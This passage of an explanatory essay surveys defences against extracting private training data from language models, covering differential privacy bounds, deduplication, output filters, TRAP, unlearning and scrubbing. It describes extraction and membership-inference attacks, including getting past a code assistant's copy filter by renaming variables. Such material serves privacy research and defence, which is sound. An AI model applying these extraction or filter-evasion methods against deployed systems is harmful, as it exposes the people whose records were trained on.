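With $C$ = 1, a gradient of length 40 shrinks to length 1, and a gradient of length 0.3 is unchanged. Adding or removing Tom's email can now change the sum of the gradients by at most 1. The most that one record can change the result of a calculation is the calculation's *sensitivity*, and without a limit on it, no fixed amount of noise would be enough. A high limit requires more noise, while a low one distorts the result by shrinking too many records. NIST's draft describes the same tradeoff for private sums in general.

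Next the program adds Gaussian noise to the sum, divides by the expected batch size $B$, and updates the weights $\theta$ with a step size $\eta$:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\tilde g.$$

Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal give a standard formula for how much noise a single release needs, which in this notation is

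$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.000001, σ is about 10.6. Tom's email can therefore move the weights in any direction by less than a tenth of the typical noise in that direction. But suppose all 1,000 emails push the weights in the same direction because they follow the same rule of English grammar. Their clipped gradients can add up to a length of 1,000, about 94 times the noise, so the model can learn the rule without learning the password.

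It also explains why private training works better with large batches, since the signal grows with batch size but the noise doesn't. Google trained the language model VaultGemma with DP and cut its training sequences to 1,024 tokens, partly to allow larger batches, according to *VaultGemma* (2025). The noise still reduces accuracy, sometimes by a lot.

The last part of the step is to account for the privacy spent. Random sampling helps here, because Tom's email has only a 1-in-500 chance of being in the batch. If the attacker can't tell which emails the program drew, the cost of the step falls from ε = 0.5 to

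$$\ln\left(1 + q\,(e^{0.5}-1)\right) \approx 0.0013,$$

and δ falls by a factor of 500. Five hundred steps amount to roughly one pass through the mail. Simple addition puts their total cost at ε ≈ 0.65 and δ = 0.000001.

In practice, developers use software called a *privacy accountant*, which tracks how the noise from many steps combines and calculates a much smaller total privacy loss than simple addition does. These totals seem to overstate the loss only slightly. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier membership-inference experiments came close to the calculated limits. In those experiments, the attacker had the target record and all the other data, and only had to decide whether the target was in the training set.

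The guarantee of differential privacy assumes that the program does what the mathematics describes. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal report a flaw in many implementations of a related method, which adds noise from a Laplace distribution. Because computers store numbers with limited precision, there are gaps between the values the noise can take, and an attacker can exploit them with a few queries. NIST's draft advises developers to use well-tested libraries instead of writing their own.

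### What the guarantee says about extraction

An extraction attack can also serve as a membership test. Suppose an attack recovers the marigold password from half of the models trained with the email. On models trained without the email, it would succeed only as often as a lucky guess. Someone who already knew the password could run the attack and conclude that the email was in the training data if the password came out, and that it wasn't otherwise. The test's true-positive rate would be the attack's success rate, and its false-positive rate would be the lucky-guess rate. DP limits how high the true-positive rate can be for a given false-positive rate, so it also limits extraction.

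Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, work out the exact limit. Their attacker can know the text that comes before the secret and all the rest of the training data. The attacker can send any number of prompts, sees the model's probability for every next token, and finally submits a list of $m$ guesses. Let κ be the chance that the best possible list contains the secret when the attacker has no access to the model. Under pure ε-DP,

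$$\text{chance of success} \le e^{\varepsilon}\kappa.$$

With (ε, δ)-DP the bound is higher by δ. Only the length of the final list matters, so asking the model more questions doesn't weaken the bound.

They then turn the bound into a rule about how hard a secret must be to guess. The measure is *min-entropy*, $H$, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability of the secret's most likely value. If there are $N$ equally likely values, $H$ is simply $\log_2 N$. A list of $m$ guesses contains the secret with probability at most $m \cdot 2^{-H}$. To keep the attacker's success below a chosen risk τ, it is enough that $e^{\varepsilon} m\, 2^{-H} \le \tau$. Taking logarithms gives

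$$H \ge \varepsilon \log_2 e + \log_2\frac{m}{\tau}.$$

The rule covers risks of up to one half. For one guess and a risk of 1%, the last term is 6.6 bits. The first term adds 2.9 bits at ε = 2, so the secret needs about 9.5 bits. At ε = 8, the first term adds 11.5 bits, so the secret needs about 18.2 bits.

A random ten-digit number has 33 bits and passes easily at both settings, but a real phone number may not. An attacker who knows that the company's numbers all start with 202-555 has only four digits left to guess, or 13.3 bits. That is enough at ε = 2, where the bound is 0.07%, but too few at ε = 8, where the bound is 30%. The password would have 32.5 bits if Tom's colleague had drawn its two words at random from a list of 7,776 and added two random digits. People seldom choose passwords at random, so the true figure is probably much lower.

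A diagnosis is much easier to guess. If a patient has one of 16 equally likely conditions, the secret has 4 bits, and an attacker without the model guesses correctly 6% of the time. At ε = 2 the bound rises to 46%. Che and colleagues construct a procedure that satisfies DP at ε = 2 and reaches this bound, so a better proof couldn't lower it. In this case, the procedure would publish the patient's true diagnosis 46% of the time and a wrong one otherwise. There is no reason to expect real training to behave this way, but the DP guarantee alone doesn't rule it out.

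Dana's divorce is even easier to guess because it is a yes-or-no fact. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 5% chance that the mail contains the email about her. Under pure DP, access to the model can multiply the odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The attacker's confidence can therefore rise to 28% at ε = 2 and to 99% at ε = 8.

Attacks on guessable secrets can succeed without any failure of DP. In a simulation with ε = 1 and four guesses, Che and colleagues extracted a canary 41% of the time when it had 2.5 bits of min-entropy. Guessing alone would have worked 36% of the time. With a 10-bit canary, the same procedure succeeded only 1% of the time. A report that a model trained with DP leaked personal data is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how easy that data was to guess.

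### When the attacker will take any email

An untargeted attacker wants the whole email, which is far harder to guess than any one fact in it. Huang and colleagues' best system had a perplexity of about 16 on the Enron emails, or four bits per token. The email to Tom has roughly 70 tokens, which suggests about 280 bits. Min-entropy can be much lower than this average, but even a fifth of it, 56 bits, exceeds the 30.5 bits that the rule requires for 5,000 guesses and a 1% risk at ε = 8.

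An attacker who will accept any email has 500,000 chances to succeed, but adding the bounds for the individual emails limits how many the attacker can expect to recover. Suppose every email has at least 56 bits of min-entropy even for someone who knows all the others. At ε = 8 and δ = 0.000001, an attacker who makes 5,000 guesses can then expect to recover at most about 0.5 emails. Huang and colleagues got 656 good reconstructions from their leakiest system with the same number of guesses. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 656 includes partial matches and short or formulaic emails have fewer than 56 bits, but the gap is still very large.

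Nearly all of the 0.5 comes from δ, which applies to each of the 500,000 emails. For this threat, lowering ε from 8 to 2 would hardly change the total, but lowering δ a hundredfold would cut it to about 0.005.

The best argument for differential privacy is that it protects the full text of every email that appears once in the training data, without anyone having to read the emails. Scrubbing, by contrast, left more than 99% of the Enron emails unchanged.

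### Records that appear more than once

The calculation changes if Tom's colleague sent the email to several people and each copy is in the training data. By group privacy, $k$ copies multiply ε by $k$, and the rule becomes

$$H \ge k\varepsilon \log_2 e + \log_2\frac{m}{\tau}.$$

For one guess and a 1% risk, these are the bits that a secret needs:

| Copies | ε = 2 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 18.2 |
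| 2 | 12.4 | 29.7 |
| 3 | 15.3 | 41.3 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 64.4 |
| 10 | 35.5 | 122.1 |

Under pure DP, the random ten-digit number, which has 33 bits, passes with up to nine copies at ε = 2 but only two at ε = 8. DP-SGD adds a δ, which also grows with the number of copies. At ε = 2, a δ of 0.000001 grows to 0.3% for five copies and 2.5% for six, so the ten-digit number would pass with at most five. A more exact analysis of the noise could raise that limit.

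For the diagnosis, a second copy removes nearly all protection. The first copy raises the bound on the attacker's success from 6% to 46%, so the attacker still fails at least 54% of the time. Under DP, the second copy can reduce that failure rate by at most a factor of 7.4, to about 7%, which raises the bound on success to 93%.

Che and colleagues also tested repeated canaries in practice. They fine-tuned Pythia-410m, a small open model, with DP at values of ε from 0.05 to 16, and planted canaries up to eight times. They measured how much a canary's presence in the training data raised the model's score on it, from 0 to 1. With DP, the rise was never more than 0.006, and they extracted nothing. Without DP, it was 0.007 for one copy, 0.035 for two, 0.178 for four and 0.552 for eight.

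The private models did far better than the guarantee requires. At ε = 1 the theory allows a rise of 0.46 for a single copy, so a result near zero is not a real test of the theory. The limit was low enough for the experiment to reveal a violation in only eight of the 28 combinations, and none of those eight showed one. The experiment is better evidence that DP keeps models from memorising repeated text. It shows almost nothing about text that appears once, because this model barely memorised single canaries even without DP.

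### One person with many records

Guaranteeing DP for each email does not guarantee it for each person. According to NIST's draft, the choice of *privacy unit*, the thing that counts as one record, is in many ways more important than the value of ε. In its example of a taxi dataset, DP for single trips hides any one trip, but an attacker may still work out where a regular passenger lives.

Suppose Tom's colleague has written 300 of the company's emails. A guarantee of ε = 2 for each email becomes ε = 600 for everything the colleague wrote, which is practically no guarantee. An attacker might not be able to recover any one email, but could perhaps learn what the colleague writes about every week.

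The company can limit how much each person contributes. If it keeps at most ten emails per sender and wants ε = 2 for each person, it can train with ε = 0.2 for each email. This conversion is safe for any procedure but often adds more noise than necessary. *From One Query to Many* (2026), a survey of privacy accounting in retrieval systems, notes that analyzing the particular procedure may give a tighter result. The company could instead treat all of a sender's mail as one record, clip its combined gradient and add noise. Either way, the model learns less from the most prolific senders. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide to making artificial datasets with DP, treats such limits as a routine part of preparing data.

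Both methods need a record of who owns each text. A company has one for its mail, since every message names its sender, but no such record exists for the web. Kulynych and colleagues accept that the practical unit for models trained on internet text is the document, so their bounds then describe the risk to a document, not to a person. The reply therefore works well for fine-tuning on a company's or hospital's own data but poorly for pre-training.

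### Secrets that many people repeat

Protecting each sender doesn't protect Dana, who sent nothing. If five colleagues each mention her divorce, a guarantee of ε = 2 per sender weakens to ε = 10 for the secret. NIST's draft also notes that when one person's email describes someone else, it is unclear whose privacy a leak would violate. It concludes that defining a privacy unit for text can be difficult or impossible.

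In principle, the unit of privacy could be the secret itself, and the definition Kulynych and colleagues use allows for this. Neighbouring datasets would then differ by every record that contains the secret. But to train with that unit, the company would have to find every email about the divorce, which scrubbing tools can't do, or at least know how many there are.

Defenders of DP can say that its protection weakens gradually. If a secret appears in two people's records, the guarantee still covers it, but with ε doubled, and a long random password remains hard to recover even when several records contain it. A scrubbing tool that fails to recognise a secret leaves every copy in place. This defence is fair for passwords, but DP offers very little protection for a sensitive fact like a divorce, which is easy to guess and may circulate widely in an office.

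### Large values of epsilon

Developers often train with values of ε that guarantee very little in the worst case. According to NIST's draft, ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most settings, but many deployments use values up to 20. Kulynych and colleagues describe ε below 10 as a common rule of thumb in deep learning. With ε near 10, an attacker choosing between two equally likely answers could in theory be right more than 99% of the time. NIST's final guidelines didn't settle what the limit should be, and Gary Howarth, one of their writers, told NIST that "there is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness."

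Kulynych and colleagues answer that the fault lies mostly in the conversion from ε to risk. A single pair of ε and δ leaves out most of what is known about the noise. A fuller description is the *trade-off function* $f$, which gives the lowest false-negative rate an attacker can achieve at each false-positive rate. They prove that one formula covers three kinds of attack: singling out a person's record, inferring a fact about the person, and reconstructing the record. In each case

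$$\text{chance of success} \le 1 - f(\text{chance without the output}).$$

For Gaussian noise this becomes $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa) + \mu)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and μ is the largest shift that one record can cause, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. For a single release with δ = 0.00001, μ is about 0.5 at ε = 2 and 1.67 at ε = 8. The difference from the earlier bounds is large:

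| Secret | Guessing alone | ε = 2, pure DP | ε = 2, Gaussian noise | ε = 8, pure DP | ε = 8, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ten-digit number | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| Last four digits of a phone number | 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.06% | 30% | 2% |
| One of 16 diagnoses | 6% | 46% | 15% | 99.97% | 55% |

Software can compute the curve for DP-SGD, which isn't exactly the Gaussian one. Kulynych and colleagues used this approach when fine-tuning GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They allowed an attacker's chance of reconstructing a record to rise by at most 15 percentage points. Their more exact calculation showed that they could meet that limit with less noise, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

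Kulynych and colleagues also looked again at the state-level data from the 2020 US census, which has ε = 10.6. Under the standard conversion, an attacker's success at inferring a fact could rise by more than 99 percentage points, while their worst-case bound is 52 points. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, they put the rise below 0.001 points. This last figure is less reassuring than it looks because, under their definition, an attacker who guesses that everyone is healthy is already right 99.99% of the time and can gain at most 0.01 points. They warn that a badly chosen starting point can make a risk look smaller than it is.

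A large ε can still protect a secret, but how well depends on the secret. At ε = 8 with Gaussian noise, four unknown digits are fairly safe, but an attacker's chance of correctly guessing a patient's diagnosis could rise from 6% to 55%.

### Facts about groups

Differential privacy doesn't stop a model from learning things that are true of many people, and an attacker can apply that knowledge to one of them. NIST's draft gives the example of statistics showing that most people named Joe enjoy pumpkin spice lattes. Anyone can guess from them that a particular Joe does, even if the statistics didn't include his data.

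More seriously, a model trained on a clinic's notes might learn that patients who take a certain pair of drugs nearly always have HIV, and someone who knew a neighbour's prescriptions could then infer the neighbour's diagnosis. The usual reply is that this would happen whether or not the neighbour's notes were in the training data. DP is meant to prevent only harm that depends on a person's own record. According to the draft, it is generally impossible to prevent every such inference and still learn anything from statistics. This seems right as an answer to extraction, since the attacker has recovered nobody's notes.

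Differential privacy (DP) is less reassuring for an employer with secrets of its own. If a thousand employees send emails about a planned merger, a model trained with DP can learn about the merger just as it learns the dates of the company's holidays. Removing any one of those emails would change almost nothing, so the definition treats the merger as general knowledge.

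## The case for cheaper defences used together

An attacker who will take any training record succeeds only if the model memorises a record and generates it, the system returns it more or less intact, and the attacker can pick it out from a mass of invented text. Developers can intervene at each step, usually with little loss of accuracy. None of the usual methods comes with a guarantee, but their defenders can argue that a guarantee is worth its drawbacks only if attacks still succeed once these methods are in place.

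Combining defences might also multiply their gains. If one method cut extraction twentyfold and another blocked nine in ten of the remaining copies, the attacker would get one two-hundredth as much as before. This calculation assumes that the two methods miss different records, which may not be true.

### Removing duplicates

Web pages constantly repeat text from other pages. Developers usually drop identical documents, but quotations, adverts and legal notices still recur in pages that otherwise differ. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found millions of 400-character passages that occurred ten or more times in each of two popular training sets, even though both had already been deduplicated at the document level.

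Software can find repeated passages with a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted by the characters that follow it. Identical passages end up next to each other in the list, so they are easy to find and delete.

Repeated passages leak disproportionately often. On average, the models that Kandpal and colleagues tested generated passages that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as passages that appeared once. Their main experiment compared two models of 1.5 billion parameters, both trained on a web collection called C4. For one, the developers had first removed repeated passages of 50 tokens or more. Kandpal and colleagues drew a million samples from each model and counted the distinct 400-character training passages in them. The ordinary model produced 1,427,212 and the deduplicated one 68,090, about a twentieth as many. Deduplication did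 not make the model worse at predicting text.

These models are old and small by current standards, but the experiment is a fair test of an untargeted attack because nobody chose in advance which passages to look for. Deduplication also doesn't require a list of secrets.

Deduplication did less to hinder the attacker's second step, ranking the output. Kandpal and colleagues measured this by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training passage scores higher than a randomly chosen new one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 for the test based on file compression, but only from 0.88 to 0.87 for the test based on a second language model. They suspect that the few passages a deduplicated model still emits are unusual, which makes them easier to recognise. If so, the records that still leak after one defence are not a random sample, and the twentyfold gain can't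 simply be multiplied by the gain from the next defence.

A company's mail is full of duplicates because replies quote earlier messages. If ten replies quote the email to Tom in full, deduplication can reduce eleven copies to one. But many mail programs put a mark at the start of each quoted line, which breaks an exact match. Kandpal and colleagues call detecting looser duplicates a challenging open problem. If five colleagues each describe Dana's divorce in their own words, there are no duplicates to remove. Even when deduplication works, it leaves one copy in the data, and *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) warns that the method is not sufficient to remove bank passwords or medical records.

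### Blocking copies on the way out

If the model has memorised the email anyway, the company can still compare the model's output with the training data and block whatever matches. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has offered such a filter, which suppresses suggestions that match about 150 characters of public code.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a stricter version. Before the model adds a token, their program checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data. If it would, the program sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another. The program stores the sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored sequence but occasionally reports a match for one that isn't stored. For an 800-gigabyte training set, the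 table took up 1.6 gigabytes when it held only repeated sequences and 40.5 gigabytes when it held all of them. With the smaller table, the program would not block Tom's email, since it appears only once. A company with half a million emails could easily store a table of all its sequences.

On models of up to six billion parameters, the filter made continuations of training passages much less similar to the originals, even when those passages appeared many times in the training data. It hardly changed text that wasn't copied.

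The filter still let near-copies through. When it blocked the memorised token, the models often continued with a misspelling, a different capital letter or "&" for "and", and then returned to the memorised text. A model under this filter might write "If the server goes down" instead of "If the server falls over" and then reveal the rest of the email. The password is probably shorter than ten tokens, so the filter would not catch it once the words before it had changed.

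People can also get round a filter with an ordinary prompt. Copilot would not complete a famous piece of code from the video game *Quake* until Ippolito and colleagues gave the variables French names. In models with no filter, they found up to twice as much memorised text when they counted near-copies as well as exact ones. A developer could block looser matches too, but would then block more innocent text and still could not list every possible disguise. A filter also protects only the copy of the model that the company runs, because anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without it.

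### Learning less from any single record

It would be better if the model never memorised the email. The easiest way to reduce memorisation is to stop training earlier. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models on student essays, invented job applications and clinical case reports. Developers normally end training when the loss on unseen text stops improving, but memorisation of private details kept rising until training had run about ten times as long. Stopping at the normal point therefore prevented much of the memorisation. Smaller learning rates and larger datasets also reduced it.

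Early stopping works least well for rare details. In one experiment, the answer to 20 of 2,000 training examples was a random number that appeared nowhere in the text, so the model could only memorise it. The other 1,980 examples kept the overall loss improving for several more passes through the data, and each pass strengthened the model's memory of the 20 numbers. It ended up memorising them far more strongly than a model trained on those 20 examples alone. Early stopping has much the same weakness with the marigold password, because the ordinary English in half a million emails determines when training stops.

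Another defence, Goldfish loss, leaves a pseudorandom subset of tokens out of the training loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them. If it skipped one token in four, the model would have to guess about 17 of the 70 tokens in Tom's email. Even if it guessed each one correctly half the time, it would reproduce the whole email only about once in 130,000 attempts. But the model would still train on the other three quarters of the email, and the password would be in the skipped quarter only by chance.

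TRAP, the method that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose, chooses the tokens by measuring memorisation. They split the data into two halves and train an ordinary reference model on one. They then train the model they intend to release on the other half, with this loss for each token:

$$-\log p(x_t) + w \cdot \max\bigl(0,\ \log p(x_t) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t) - a\bigr).$$

Both probabilities depend on the text before the token. The first term is the usual training loss. The second is a penalty with weight $w$, which applies only when the model's probability for the token exceeds the reference model's by more than an allowance $a$. Both models can learn that a day of the week often follows "until", so the day incurs little penalty. The marigold password can incur a larger one because only the model being trained has seen it. With $w = 1$, the two terms cancel once the password's probability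 passes the allowance, and training on the email stops raising it. A larger $w$ brings the probability back down.

*The Secret Sharer* used a similar comparison between two halves of the data to find sentences to delete, whereas TRAP uses it during training and keeps the sentences. Neither method needs anyone to identify the private words, so TRAP suits an untargeted threat better than most alternatives to differential privacy. The data must be deduplicated first, because if copies of the email fall into both halves, the reference model also learns the password and the penalty disappears.

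Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared TRAP with differential privacy and about a dozen other methods, on models of up to eight billion parameters. They measured memorisation in four ways and reported the worst score. Almost all the general-purpose methods, a group that included Goldfish loss, left memorisation close to that of an undefended model. TRAP brought it near the level of a model that had never trained on the data, with little drop in accuracy. In the test with 20 random numbers, the loss on unseen text rose by only a few thousandths. Differential privacy came close to the same protection only when the model's loss was several times that of the undefended model.

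These are the best results so far for a cheaper defence, but the released model learns from only half the data. The scores cover marked private details such as names and diagnoses, so they don't directly measure how much of a whole email would leak. The attacks also weren't designed around the defence, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say that attackers who train their own comparison models remain untested.

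### A secret the model can copy

Fine-tuning for chatbots already leaves many tokens out of the loss. Each training example pairs a request with a reply, and the loss usually covers only the reply. Schwarzschild and colleagues found with their planted codes that, in this setup, how well the model memorises a secret in the reply depends on whether the request also contains it.

They measured the gap on a more useful task by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to classify bank customers' questions, which raised its accuracy from 56% to over 91%. Some replies also had to include a four-digit code. When the question contained the code for the model to copy, typical exposure was still below 1.2, out of a possible 13.3, after 64 repetitions. Exposure reached the maximum within 16 repetitions when only the reply contained the code.

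Incomplete scrubbing matters for anyone who combines defences, because it can make a model more likely to memorise a secret. If a tool removes a password from the request but misses it in the reply, the model can no longer predict the password by copying it from the request and has to memorise it instead. Leaving both copies in place would probably be safer than removing only the first, though a company should remove both.

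The timing of the repetitions also changed the results. With a constant learning rate, eight appearances early in training gave a typical exposure of 3.7, and eight late ones gave 13.3. When the learning rate shrank towards zero, the late appearances gave 1.3. Even where readings are low, Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend scrubbing and robust training as well.

### Unlearning

All these methods act before anyone has noticed a leak. Unlearning is for afterwards, when Dana finds out about the email and asks the company to remove it. The only sure method is to retrain the model without the email, which is expensive. Approximate methods start from the finished model and change it as little as possible. The simplest runs training in reverse on the unwanted record:

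$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{loss}(\text{record}).$$

Ordinary training makes a record more probable by subtracting the gradient of the loss on that record, so adding the gradient makes the record less probable. Developers usually alternate this step with normal training on other text so that the model can still write English.

A model can assign the email a low probability while its weights still hold it. Researchers have repeatedly recovered supposedly unlearned text by briefly fine-tuning the model on a small amount of related material. Suppose the company unlearns the email to Tom, and someone then fine-tunes the model on a few other messages about the server. If the model starts completing the password again, and none of those messages contains it, the weights must still have held it. An attacker needs the weights or a fine-tuning service to do this, so unlearning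 is a more reasonable defence when outsiders can only prompt the model.

Reverse training can also go too far. If the model assigns the email a much lower probability than comparable emails it was not trained on, an attacker can reverse the membership test and treat the low probability as a sign that the email was in the training data. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore designed their scores to count this as leakage.

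The bigger problem with unlearning, when any record may leak, is that somebody has to identify the record to remove. Unlearning can deal with an email after a complaint, but it doesn't protect the other 499,999 emails, and removing one record may change how exposed the others are.

### Scrubbing and differential privacy on the same data

The best-known test of combined defences is *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023). The researchers fine-tuned several sizes of GPT-2 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, Enron emails and Yelp reviews of healthcare providers. They trained models with no defence, with scrubbing, with differential privacy at ε = 8, and with both. The scrubbing tool masked 21 kinds of detail. The privacy unit was a single record, not a person.

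Lukas and colleagues ran three attacks on personal details. In *extraction*, the attacker knows nothing about the data, samples about four million tokens from the model and collects the names that come out. They left out names that the public GPT-2 also produced, since those might not have come from the private data. In *reconstruction*, the attacker has a sentence with a name blanked out, such as "[MASK] was admitted to the hospital", and tries to fill the gap by generating 64 candidate names and keeping the one that makes the whole sentence most probable. In *inference*, the attacker also has a list of 100 names that includes the right one.

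These are the results for GPT-2 Large on the court cases:

| | No defence | DP | Scrubbing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Extraction: share of personal details recovered | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Extraction: share of output that was genuine | 30% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Reconstruction: correct names | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Inference: correct names | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
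| Membership inference (AUC) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |

The paper is best known for finding that 3% leakage remains under DP, but the figure varied between datasets. DP cut extraction from 7.2% to 2.3% on Enron and from 13.6% to 6.5% on the health reviews.

This leakage is consistent with the guarantee, which weakens for any name that appears in several records. Lukas and colleagues found that names leaked roughly in proportion to how often they occurred. Undefended models sometimes leaked details that occurred only once, but the DP models never did. The DP models also leaked no real phone numbers from the Enron data.

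Some of the 3% may not be memorisation. The figure was about the same for three sizes of model, while leakage from the undefended models rose from 9% to 23% with size. A model that has learned what names in European court cases look like will produce some real ones by chance, and leaving out the public model's names wouldn't remove those. The inference result is harder to attribute to chance, since the attack was right 8% of the time and guessing would be right about 1%.

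The zeros for scrubbing have the same flaw as those in Huang and colleagues' Enron experiment, because Lukas and colleagues also removed personal details and counted leaks with the same software for both. They cite tests in which comparable software found 77% to 93% of such details, and conclude from this that scrubbing cannot fully prevent leaks.

The last row of the table matters most for an attacker who will take any record. Scrubbing left an AUC of 0.82, so an attacker could still tell training sentences from new ones fairly well. With DP, the attacker could only guess. Scrubbing removed the repeated names that DP let through, while DP protected the rest of each sentence. Lukas and colleagues conclude that scrubbing is still necessary, but they suggest scrubbing only the details that occur too often for DP to protect, which might recover some of the lost accuracy. Their results are good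 evidence for combining defences, but not for dropping DP.

### Secrets on a list

A company could also design its noise to protect the particular secrets it cares about. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a trading firm that trains a coding assistant on its own software. The firm owns the data and doesn't mind if employees learn that a secret algorithm exists, but it wants to stop them from recovering the code.

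"Hush!" gives a formal guarantee, but a narrower one than differential privacy. For each secret, the firm states an attacker's chance of guessing it without the model and the highest chance it will accept with the model. The method then gives each training example a weight between 0 and 1, making the total weight as large as possible while limiting the combined weight of examples that share a secret. Training draws examples in proportion to their weights and adds just enough noise to meet the firm's limit for every secret. Without the weights, one secret that appeared in hundreds of files would set the noise level for the whole dataset.

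Ganesh and colleagues tested this with a very small model on the abstracts of 1.7 million scientific papers. They treated 100,000 fairly rare words as secrets, each appearing in roughly 50 to 100 abstracts. The method needed about an eighth of the noise used in private training on the unweighted data, and its test loss was about 7.5% lower. They calculated the noise as if the dataset and batches were ten times their real size, to imitate a larger project.

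The method needs a list of secrets and a record of which examples contain each one. It uses that record to set the weights and the noise, so a secret that nobody listed has no limit on its total weight and no stated level of protection, though the noise may still help. Ganesh and colleagues say that defining the secrets and finding the examples that contain them is perhaps the hardest part of using the method, and they leave it to future work. "Hush!" is therefore useful for a firm with known trade secrets, but does little to stop an attacker who is after any data they can get.

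### The records that averages hide

A twentyfold reduction in leaked passages doesn't help Dana if her email still leaks. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, raise this objection to how researchers test defences that have no privacy guarantee. They imagine a "defence" that publishes only whether one person's record is in the data. It gives that person no privacy, but it passes the usual tests, and its score improves as the tester adds more records.

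They then showed that real models behave a little like this. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, and a membership attack that compares models trained with and without a given image. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 4% of training images overall. It succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most exposed image, measured across 20,000 trained models. The most exposed images tended to be odd, such as a boat on land or people labelled as a truck.

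Training 20,000 models to test each defence isn't practical. Aerni and colleagues instead planted 500 canaries that resembled the most exposed images, trained 64 models per defence, and adapted the attacks and canaries to each defence. Across five defences, they measured between two and more than 50 times as much leakage as the usual test had found. One defence, which trained its final model only on synthetic images, looked among the safest in the usual test, but the attack detected 72% of its mislabelled canaries. Another came with a proof that it leaked nothing about an image if an attacker queried the model only about that image. The proof didn't account for near-duplicates, and when the data included them, the attack detected 53% of the canaries.

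Aerni and colleagues found that DP-SGD protected the canaries better than any of the five other defences, even with so little noise that ε was in the thousands or higher, too large for a meaningful privacy guarantee. At similar accuracy, those defences leaked at least 5.5 times as much.

There is a reasonable case for cheaper defences, and Aerni and colleagues set out part of it themselves. Supporters argue that the worst situations DP allows for are unrealistic. Most encryption similarly relies on methods such as AES, which have no proof of security, because methods with a proof are much slower. The experiments also tested only membership in a set of photographs, not the extraction of text, and none of the five defences tested was deduplication or an output filter. Two of the five were slightly more accurate than the best DP-SGD model.

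The comparison with encryption is weaker than it sounds. Cryptographers trust AES because experts have failed to break it for decades, while Aerni and colleagues got past all five defences with fairly simple changes to a known attack. The point about membership is stronger, since poor results on membership don't show that anyone could extract the record. They do show that a low average can hide a badly exposed record, in text as well. TRAP's test with 20 rare numbers partly answers this criticism, but it still averages over the 20.

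DP-SGD can work in practice even when ε is too large to give a meaningful guarantee, so defenders can also add a little noise and claim no guarantee. Ganesh and colleagues tried this while training language models from scratch on educational web pages. They gave each model the start of a training passage and checked whether its most likely continuation matched the original. A small amount of noise barely affected the loss on new text but greatly reduced the share of passages the model completed. Most of the passages it still completed under heavier noise were predictable anyway, such as "6789" after "12345". That share is an average over a sample of the training data, so it could be close to zero while a rare email like the one to Tom remained exposed.

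## The case that private content in text cannot be recognised in advance

Brown and colleagues think that scrubbing would not be enough even if detectors, which keep improving, one day found every name, number and diagnosis. Whether a passage is private often depends on facts that appear nowhere in it, so better software can't always tell from the passage alone. Their 2022 paper makes this argument without experiments, but researchers have since tested whether text still identifies people once the names are gone, which is a closely related question.

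### Who said it to whom

Brown and colleagues argue that to preserve privacy, a language model must reveal secrets only in the right contexts and only to the right people. To meet that standard by scrubbing, a developer would have to know in which contexts people may share each secret, which text contains it and who already knows it.

Their account of context comes from *contextual integrity*, a theory by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. It describes any flow of information by five features: the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, the type of information and the terms on which the sender passes it on. Changing any of these can turn an acceptable disclosure into a violation. Dana can tell a friend about her custody hearing, but if the friend tells Tom, even in the same words, the friend has probably broken a confidence. A chatbot that told a stranger would do more harm. If Dana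 had written about the hearing on a public blog, few people would object to any of these disclosures.

A detector can use only the text itself. A phone number is sensitive if it belongs to a private person and harmless if it belongs to a shop, but the digits don't show which. A crisis counsellor may pass on a client's messages only if the client is in danger. Brown and colleagues mention a real text helpline that gave conversations to a company that wanted to train customer-service models. Deleting the names wouldn't answer the objection that the clients never meant their messages for any such use.

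Whether text is private can also change after training. More than 300 journalists worked in secret on the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore shell companies. When they published their findings, most of what they had written to each other stopped being secret, but their sources' names must stay secret permanently. A model trained on scrubbed text reflects what was judged private on the date of scrubbing, even if that judgement later becomes wrong.

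### Secrets without a format or an edge

Even phone numbers and addresses don't always appear in a recognisable format. People write "first initial last name at gmail dot com", or spell out half the digits of a social security number. A sentence such as "Did you hear she's getting a divorce?" contains no name, but it identifies Alice to anyone who has read the previous message about her.

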